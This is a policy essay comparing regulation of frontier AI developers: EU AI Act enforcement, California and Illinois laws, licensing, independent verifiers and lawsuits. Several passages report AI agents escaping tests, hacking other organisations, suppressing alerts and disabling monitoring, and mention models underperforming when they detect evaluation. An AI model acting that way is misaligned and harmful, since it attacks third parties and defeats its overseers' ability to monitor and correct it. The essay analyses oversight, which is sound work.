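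The developer has to update the report when something undermines its reasoning, such as a near miss or a new tool that makes the model more capable. It must update reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. The framework is reviewed every year, or sooner if the developer has reason to doubt it. The review covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the developer has followed it.

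Incident reports have separate deadlines, counted from when a developer learns that its model was involved: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI's staff linked the Hugging Face intrusion to their models on 20 July 2026. If the commitment applied, the first report was due by 25 July. California's 15-day limit would have allowed until 4 August if the incident qualified.

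California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks, with some redactions allowed, but signatories to the Code must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce risk. A European watchdog group would therefore find it harder to do what The Midas Project did in California. The EU relies on its officials to find violations.

The Code also leaves more to the companies than the case for public standards would suggest. They choose the tiers and make the first judgement about what is acceptable. Unlike in California, an official can ask them to justify both and assess the answer against terms the company did not write, such as "appropriate" and "state of the art".

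### What signing the Code does

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the Act is binding. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by adhering to the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if it used other methods. Signing does not give a company immunity, and its legal duty is still the one in the Act.

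The Commission's list has 28 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small companies that train no models near the threshold. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). No major Chinese developer is on the list.

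A company that does not sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance and explain why they are adequate, and the Commission assesses the explanation. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission's guidelines promise signatories increased trust and tell other companies to expect more requests for information. Because Meta refused the Code, it must write its own account of compliance for the Commission, which has already approved the Code.

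### The AI Office's powers

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. During the first year, officials depended on developers to give them access to models voluntarily. Pisonero Hernández reported, for example, that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, and that Virkkunen expected such access to become mandatory, where necessary, from August 2026.

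The European Commission can now demand documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis, purpose, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers. A company's lawyers can reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

If documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, specifies that officials can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, with up to as much access as the company's own employees have. They can also require the company to switch off logging of their activity. This matters because a developer that could watch the tests could train its next model to pass them.

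Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also ask a developer to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and legal representatives in the EU. It can request mitigation measures once an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, and it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The compliance power does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties, so on a literal reading the Commission cannot simply order a developer to meet them. It would have to evaluate the model first, act to restrict or remove it, or seek a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A developer that wanted to resist an order would probably begin with this argument.

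The 2026 regulation lets the Commission act faster in an emergency by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens any proceeding. This power is the nearest thing in EU law to a veto over a release. To use it, the Commission must show urgency because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and make a provisional finding that the developer has broken the Act.

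Outside emergencies, the process is slower. A company facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can inspect the evidence against it. A company can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make these legally binding instead of ordering its own measures. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, where companies often change their conduct without a finding that they broke the law.

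### What the Office has done so far

The AI Office prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff work with a developer on how the company assesses and reduces risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes them as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Office held these dialogues throughout the first year and expected, if anything, to intensify them after August 2026.

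There is a good case for starting with dialogue. A developer can tell officials about a weakness without first asking its lawyers how the admission would sound in court, and it can repair a test environment much faster than a regulator can win a case. But dialogues are mostly private, so outsiders cannot tell whether one fixed a problem or only produced assurances. Christoph warns that developers would see from vague results how reluctant the Office is to confront them.

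The Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. A law-firm commentary on Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, gives 29 August. That cannot be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received them. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and other questions covered copyright and training data.

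In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. The Commission had announced no formal proceeding against a model developer by 6 December 2026, though some news reports called the requests an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, found the position unchanged two days later.

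A proceeding would raise the question of whether the Act covers the escapes, since they happened during tests and the Act exempts research activities. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. But some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market.

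The official's answer fits poorly with a preventive duty. If the Act applies only after an escape, a developer has no duty under it to build a secure test environment, and the Commission would be punishing the harm instead of the failure to prepare for it. The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was already selling it. If it was on sale in the EU, Article 55 already applied to it, and the Code treats a model's risks before and after release together. It is harder to argue that Article 55 applied to the unreleased prototype, which did most of the damage. Under the Commission's guidelines, internal use counts as placing a model on the market only if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU.

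Politics may also influence what the Commission does. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal probes to add to the tension. This complicates the case for public standards, because although a public authority is accountable to more people than a company is, those people include trading partners and heads of government with other priorities.

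### Can the Office match the developers?

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more people in the 2027 budget. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 staff in the safety unit alone. They had assumed that the systemic-risk duties would cover between five and 15 companies. The safety team's 38 people would provide between two and eight officials for each company, if they all worked only on those duties.

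The workload could also grow without any new companies. The chairs warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, far more than the handful they had in mind. The European Commission is reviewing the threshold. Raising it would let the Office concentrate on the most capable models, but would release some developers from duties they have already begun to meet.

Money and hiring rules are part of the difficulty. The chairs contrasted the Office with the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no law to enforce but has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying far more than government normally does and sending recruiters to California. They feared that many such experts would choose London if the Office followed ordinary EU procedures.

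Critics conclude that the Office cannot judge plans that even the people who wrote them barely understand. They argue that a public standard will be either too vague to matter or quickly out of date, a view that also underlies California's approach.

Supporters answer that a regulator does not need to build a model to examine the argument for releasing it. The company has to do the tests, write the justification and state when that justification would fail. An official then looks for a missing step, an untested assumption or a result that does not support the conclusion, which takes skill but fewer people. The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It is also building its own secure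 test environments for the most advanced models, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported.

That answer works best when a company's report contains the relevant evidence, because an official can't spot an omission without knowing what the report should have included. OpenAI's early warnings about its agents in May and June 2026 were in internal alerts and staff messages. An official reading a well-argued model report would have had little reason to ask for them.

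The early record does not settle the dispute. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that helped organise a call for firm enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months in, the Office had sent dozens of requests and opened no case. But enforcement of the closest precedent, the EU's Digital Services Act, also began slowly. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months but imposed no fine in the first year.

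### Approval before release

Under the Code, a developer hands over its report by the day of release and does not wait for a reply. Some critics of self-regulation want to bar the release of any powerful model until a public authority has examined it. Many countries already regulate medicines and nuclear reactors this way.

Shifting the burden of proof to the company matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. In California, the attorney general would have to prove that the model had it, so uncertainty would favour the company. Under a licensing system, the company could not release the model until it showed that the model lacked long-range autonomy or that its safeguards were sufficient anyway.

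Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have pressed for a similar authority in the United States. Their 2023 framework for AI legislation called for an independent body to license developers of the most sophisticated models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, was narrower. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and would ban their deployment unless the developer took part and gave the department what it requested, including code and model weights.

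As introduced, the bill would require companies to take part in the tests before releasing a model. It sets no pass mark, so a company could still release a model that performed alarmingly. It would not itself create a licensing system, but the department would use what it learned to propose to Congress a permanent system that could include licences. The bill would make compulsory the kind of evidence-gathering that SB 53's supporters want, with the government doing the tests.

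China already checks some generative AI services before the public can use them. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, officials review the material and test the service before they accept the filing, so it works much like a licence. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator in charge.

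The Chinese standard is more specific than anything in the EU Code. A technical document from 2024 requires a company to draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. It also requires testing whether the model refuses the questions it should and answers the rest. But most of the 31 risks it lists concern content, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", and few relate closely to cyberattacks or loss of control. The measures also exempt research that provides no service to the public, so they would not cover a model's escape from an internal test.

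| | Before release, a developer must | If officials do nothing | To block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a transparency report | The release goes ahead | The attorney general can sue for penalties but has no veto under SB 53 |
| EU | Notify the Commission and, under the Code, deliver a model report | The release goes ahead | The Commission must show urgency and a provisional breach |
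| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Take part in federal tests and hand over requested material | The bill requires participation, not a result | The government must show that the developer did not take part |
| China | Assess the service and file with the regulator | The service stays closed to the public | The regulator can decline the filing |

### Delay, capture and false assurance

Opponents of requiring approval before release argue first that it would cause delay. Developers now replace frontier models every few months, so a long review could leave a model nearly obsolete before anyone could use it. Delay can also reduce safety, because hospitals and software companies would wait longer for tools that find flaws in their systems while attackers used models from elsewhere. Supporters reply that a deadline would limit the wait and that the authority could give vetted users earlier access.

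A deadline doesn't settle what happens if the authority misses it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an office with 38 safety staff will approve models because it has run out of time, and companies will avoid the burden of proof. If it counts as refusal, the staff shortage will block models that nobody decided to ban. Licensing therefore needs a well-staffed authority even more than the EU's present system does. China's 302 filings show that officials can process many services, but those officials were mostly checking what a chatbot would say, which is much easier than checking whether an agent would escape.

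Capture is the risk that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. An expensive approval process might protect large developers, which can afford licensing staff, from smaller rivals that cannot. Capture can also come through experts, since the people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that build them. To address this, the EU's 2026 regulation requires the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with any AI company over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude an expert, and Christoph describes the pool of qualified evaluators as small.

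Supporters of public standards can fairly reply to critics worried about regulatory capture that companies have even more control when they write their own standards. A regulator under industry influence still has published rules, and courts can review its decisions and legislators can question it. But capture does more damage in a licensing system than in the EU's, because a license granted too easily can make a dangerous release look legitimate.

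Official approval may falsely assure customers, insurers and the company's own staff that a model is safe when it has only passed the tests available at the time. Models can also behave differently when tested, and the Code's definition of deception includes a model that notices an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. Officials who have approved a model also have a reason to defend their decision when warnings arise.

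Licensing could reduce this danger if approval expired and came with conditions. The Code already requires developers to state what would invalidate their reasoning and to revise their reports after near misses. An authority could make those statements conditions of a licence, so that a warning like OpenAI's alert of 27 June would suspend permission until someone had explained it. But the authority would also have to approve training or internal testing to cover models that are never released, such as OpenAI's prototype. That would involve officials in the laboratory's work long before there was a product to license.

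## Licensed independent verifiers

The EU's AI Office struggles to recruit specialists from the laboratories it supervises. A bigger budget would help. Some people would rather make AI companies pay private specialists to check them, and have the state supervise the specialists.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose licensed private regulators for AI in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate for a certain kind of accident, and requires AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. The regulator decides how to achieve those outcomes, including what to test and how often to inspect. Private regulators compete for the companies' business, and government revokes the licence of any regulator that fails to achieve the outcomes.

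Legislatures are bad at designing tests, while developers design good ones but profit from passing them. A licensed verifier can pay market salaries, spread the cost of a new method over several clients, and change the method without waiting for a new statute, which matters because tests can go out of date within months. Competition also gives verifiers a reason to invent better tests, because one that offers an equally reliable check at half the price will win clients.

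The alternative, relying on what companies publish, has a poor history. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding even though the evidence existed. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes their passage on this in arguing against SB 53.

The obvious danger is that companies would hire the least strict verifier. Hadfield and Clark rely on licensing to prevent this, since a verifier that lost its licence for being lax would lose its whole business. But it is difficult for government to detect a lax verifier when disasters are rare. Suppose ten companies hire the same verifier. If it works well, each company has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and if it is lax, the chance is one in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% with a good verifier and about 37% with a lax one. If government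 initially thought the verifier was equally likely to be good or lax, then after ten years without a catastrophe it should still put the chance that the verifier is lax at nearly 30%.

These numbers are invented. The problem is much smaller for common accidents, which a state can count. For catastrophic risks, government would have to judge verifiers on their staff, their methods and the lesser failures they caught. A verifier's record on incidents like those in California's complaint against OpenAI would be better evidence than the absence of a disaster, and would be available sooner.

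### One audit cycle in Illinois

Illinois requires outside checks but does not license the people who carry them out. California twice came close to requiring them. SB 1047 would have required outside audits, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). SB 53 originally required them from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, finds no equivalent in California or New York law.

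Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large frontier developers do not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028. A company that crosses the $500 million revenue threshold later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is detailed enough for a reader to follow one audit from start to finish. For example, a developer might publish its framework in January 2028 and promise in it to stop any cyberattack test within one hour of a security alert.

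The developer chooses and pays its own auditor and does not need state approval for the choice. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

Over the summer, the auditors review the developer's records. The developer must give them everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published, but it may require them to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditors find that security alerts went off during nine tests. Staff stopped seven in time but took three hours to stop the other two.

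The auditors must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks. The Act does not define the phrase, so they have to decide how much compliance is enough. The section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework, review it every year, publish transparency reports, send summaries of internal risk to the state and avoid misleading statements. A separate section governs incident reports to the state, so the auditors need not check whether the developer filed those on time unless the developer promised in its framework to do so.

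If the auditors decide that the two slow responses were material deviations, they must describe and explain them and include any recommendations for improvement. They must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The report lists everyone who worked on the audit, discloses conflicts of interest and describes the method, and the lead auditor signs it.

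The developer receives the report on 1 October. By 31 October it must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

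The developer must keep the full report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, but no one else is sure to have it. Officials can ask for access, but the Act lets the developer redact what they see. Another clause exempts "any unredacted version" in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials might obtain one.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. An unfavorable report carries no penalty by itself. The attorney general would have to sue the developer for breaking its framework, but would start with an expert's signed account of how it did so. This improves on SB 53, which gives officials no such account.

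The audit checks whether the developer followed its plan, not whether the plan was good enough. A developer that had promised to stop a test within a week of an alert could take six days each time and still get a clean report. The review of internal controls comes closest to judging quality, because an auditor could object that nobody had the authority to stop a test. But the Act does not require the developer to fix what the auditor criticises.

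### California's two September laws

The original version of SB 813 was much closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal than the law Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the bill's drafts. At first, the attorney general would have appointed private bodies for renewable three-year terms to certify AI models and withdraw certification from models that fell short. If somebody sued a certified developer over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. That presumption gave companies a strong reason to buy verification, but critics could fairly call it a shield against liability.

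A later draft replaced the private certifiers with a state commission. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the commission would have written minimum standards based on existing law and advanced standards based on emerging best practice. The final law contains neither the presumption nor the commission.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can gain or lose the status of independent verification organization (IVO). The agency must consider whether the auditor has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, which keeps part of the regulatory market approach. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from rival AI companies help identify standards.

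Developers do not have to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes a "voluntary flexible framework". If a developer is audited to a recognised standard and later sued over harm, the court must treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive, which gives developers a modest incentive to pay for one.

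AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 anyone who offers, sells or conducts an audit of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law must first join a public register. Registered auditors must avoid interests that would impair their objectivity, and may not seek or accept a job with a client while auditing it. An earlier draft would have extended that ban for 12 months after the audit. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the Government Operations Agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

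Both laws provide for oversight of the verifiers. If a developer invited it, an IVO could judge the quality of a framework as well as compliance with it, since the agency will select IVOs for their skill in assessing risk. But *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) states, "Nothing requires labs to be audited."

### Executive Order N-9-26

The attacks by escaped AI agents made that gap look worse. On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, California Governor Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26*. It moves the deadline for the IVO criteria up eight months to 1 May 2027 and requires the agency to complete its first tasks under AB 1405 by 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029.

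Newsom also gave the agency until 16 November to advise on four possible changes to the law:

1. placing IVOs inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers, where they would carry out periodic audits and evaluations;
2. requiring independent verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
3. requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would test repeatedly;
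4. widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents.

As worded, the proposal would have developers' documents verified under standards that an IVO had found adequate. A private body would then decide what counts as a good enough plan, which goes further than Hadfield and Clark, who leave the choice of outcomes to government.

### The November proposals

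The agency's answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom published on 18 November, gives that decision to the state. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on it, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report recommends that the state set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Including training would cover models that are never released, such as OpenAI's prototype.

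Verifiers would need a state licence, which officials could revoke if a verifier lacked independence or technical skill. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the agency also wants the state to consider assigning verifiers to companies. Assignment would prevent developers from seeking out a lenient verifier, but it would also weaken the competition central to a regulatory market, since a verifier that found a cheaper method would gain no clients unless officials rewarded it. A surcharge on audit fees would help pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster.

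*California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, by Rob Wiblin, a supporter, gives the fullest account of the scheme. Verifiers, as he describes it, would have full access to the people and information they need, and the state would receive their findings unredacted. Illinois guarantees its officials only the redacted copy. Companies would have to prove that they complied with the standards, and a court could require any that failed to do so to prove compliance before developing more models. Doubts like those about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy would then count against the developer, as they would under a licensing system.

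The proposal would therefore have verifiers check both that a company follows its plan and that the plan meets an outside standard. The rigor of the second check would depend on standards that California has not written. The state could refer to national and international ones, and Wiblin writes that the agency approvingly cites drafts by Guidelight AI Standards. A baseline such as "maintain appropriate containment" would leave verifiers to decide what containment was appropriate, so private parties would again make that choice.

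The agency can only recommend these measures. Imposing standards on developers, licensing verifiers or shifting the burden of proof requires legislation. Legislators were due back in Sacramento on 7 December 2026. By default, a bill they passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, the month the Illinois audits begin. They could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote. If they passed it by a simple majority in a special session, it would take effect about three months later. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has welcomed the proposals on standards, verification, incident reports and emergency shutdown. Wiblin noticed that he did not mention the recommended power to cap how much computing a company devotes to AI systems that do AI research.

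### Assessors inside the laboratories

Two developers have already given outside evaluators inside access without a law requiring it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic likened them to resident bank examiners, the supervisors who work permanently inside large banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, with Apollo Research, which is known for testing whether models deceive their developers, and with Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally.

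| | Access | Publication | What the company can remove or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, for six people | METR reports, and Anthropic has no veto | Narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within a scope agreed with each organisation | Each publishes independently | Confidential information; OpenAI can also request a delay |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Whatever the audit reasonably requires, under the company's security rules | The company publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days | Trade secrets and other legally protected matters |

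Anthropic's arrangement appears to give METR more freedom than OpenAI gives its assessors, although Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. An agreed scope can exclude the most important question. For example, the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack could not cover the earlier warnings. Someone already working inside the company in late May might have heard about the first warning that week. Delay matters too, because a report on a model is much less useful once a newer model has replaced it.

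Embedded assessors lack the authority of bank examiners, who are public officials with legal powers and whom a bank cannot ask to leave. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have it there. Embedded assessors can criticise a plan as inadequate, which an Illinois auditor has no duty to do, but the company decides whether to act on the criticism. Without an external standard, they also have to argue from their own view of what is safe.

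### Levels of assurance

An auditor who spends two weeks reading documents and a team that works in the laboratory all year may both report finding no serious problems, so readers need to know how much confidence each finding deserves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify continuously, using methods designed to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

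The Illinois audit belongs near the lower end of that scale because it happens once a year and the law does not require auditors to test any models themselves. Embedded assessors provide the continuity that higher levels need, but they can still be deceived, since an assessor who depends on staff to point out the relevant logs can miss whatever nobody mentions. Brundage and colleagues treat the highest levels as not yet technically feasible, so a law requiring them now would require methods that do not exist.

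They also want the supply of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality. Wiblin, who supports compulsory verification, concedes that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to keep getting work. Licensing would let the state put some pressure on auditors too, but revoking a licence could reduce oversight. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if a state licensed it and later revoked the licence, two leading developers would lose an experienced verifier at once.

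## Enforcement through general law and the courts

Published frameworks, public standards and licensed verifiers all depend on statutes written for AI, which arrive slowly. Illinois, for example, will not require audits until 2028. But laws against fraud, hacking, negligence and nuisance are already in force. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argued for using existing law in September 2025, out of concern about ChatGPT's effect on children. "All antitrust laws apply, all consumer protection laws apply, all criminal laws apply," he said in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

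General law has no thresholds, so California's ban on breaking into computers applies equally to OpenAI, to a start-up that trains models with far less than 10^26 operations, and to a customer who deploys an agent. It also applies at every stage of a model's development and use. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), Bonta said that developers must keep their models from carrying out cyberattacks "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service". The ban was in force at the time of the Hugging Face incident, although state officials had concluded that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold and lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a test.

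Under general law, courts also judge a company by what it did, regardless of what its paperwork promised. A developer can lose in court despite having an excellent framework, and one that promised very little cannot defend itself by showing that it kept its promises. Bonta left OpenAI to work out how to make ChatGPT safer, saying, "We're interested in the outcome." SB 53 similarly lets companies choose their methods, but it also lets them write most of the standards they are judged by.

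These laws also have the advantage of being too old for AI companies to have influenced their drafting, whereas New York's legislators cut back the RAISE Act after industry pressure. A federal ban on state AI laws, which Bonta's office says it has opposed three times, would also be less likely to apply to a statute that never mentions AI.

### Shavell's four factors

The economist Steven Shavell's classic paper *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

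Liability usually works better than regulation when a company understands its risks better than officials do, because the threat of damages lets the company choose the best precautions, while a regulator might order the wrong ones. Developers do know far more about their models than any government. But Shavell allowed for an exception where the knowledge comes only from expensive research that no single firm has enough reason to do, and loss of control is partly such a case. A company cannot weigh a risk it has not understood, and OpenAI's responders did not understand an alert they saw on 27 June.

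Companies' limited ability to pay is a reason for regulation, because a company ignores any damage beyond what it can lose. For example, the imaginary developer worth $500 billion considering a risky release would spend at most $0.5 billion to avoid $10 billion in expected damage. Insurance can sometimes close that gap, since an insurer that has to pay will demand precautions, but it may not do so for AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which several non-profits filed in November 2026, cites a warning that Anthropic gave investors that month before a planned share sale. Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry might be able to cover.

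Shavell's third factor is whether the injurer would be sued at all. Victims may not sue if the harm is spread thinly among many people, appears years later or is hard to trace. The Hugging Face attack had none of these problems once OpenAI had come forward, but Hugging Face still indicated that it would not take legal action, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). By then, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, had agreed to buy Hugging Face. Other victims may never learn that they have a claim. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed later breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

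Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts handle only the cases brought to them while a regulator must monitor everyone. California's complaint lists eight lawyers under Bonta's name, while the EU's AI Office has 145 staff. The saving matters for ordinary accidents but is tiny compared with the harm from a catastrophe. If each of the 145 staff cost $200,000 a year, the office would justify its $29 million annual cost by cutting the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by three in a million.

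Shavell expected a mixture of liability and regulation to work best in many fields. The case for regulation is stronger for catastrophic AI risk than in most of them, because companies are less able to pay for larger harms, and a large enough disaster might leave nobody able to sue. But Shavell mainly compared regulation with private suits for damages. An attorney general can sue without being a victim and can ask a judge to order a company to change what it does.

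### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). His first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He accuses OpenAI of letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission and of misleading the public about how safely it tests its models.

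To support its accusation of deception, the state alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, then "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", meaning it believes they are true but has yet to prove them.

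Unlike SB 53, unfair competition law does not require the state to show that a broken promise was part of a framework required by statute. A promise in a blog post is enough if it was likely to deceive the public, so a company gains much less by keeping its ambitious promises in a separate, voluntary document.

The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a condition that harms a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK reports that the state asks the court to weigh the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users against the social value of unsafe testing. Nuisance suits over products have a mixed history. In 2017, a California appeal court upheld a judgment that made three paint companies pay for dealing with lead paint in older homes, partly because they had promoted it while knowing the danger. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court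 threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. Bonta's claim is closer to the original idea of a nuisance, since he objects to activity at OpenAI's own premises that affects other people's property.

Foreseeability matters to both claims, which is why the state relies on OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If it lost control that often, the company will have difficulty arguing that the Hugging Face attack was a freak event, and a judge has more reason to expect another. The state adds that agents obtained administrator-level access to OpenAI's critical systems. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports a further allegation, based on OpenAI's disclosure in October, that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

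The number of loss-of-control incidents is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that staff stopped within a minute and one that spent a weekend inside another company could both count. The first would be evidence that monitoring works. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face. California responds that nobody outside the company can check this. It accuses OpenAI of meeting its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times.

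OpenAI also told the Associated Press that it had published reports and strengthened its safeguards after the attack. Its objection that the suit singles it out is a weak legal defence, since other companies' failures would not excuse OpenAI's. The objection is a better policy argument, because a court order would bind only OpenAI, which had disclosed more about this incident than the law required.

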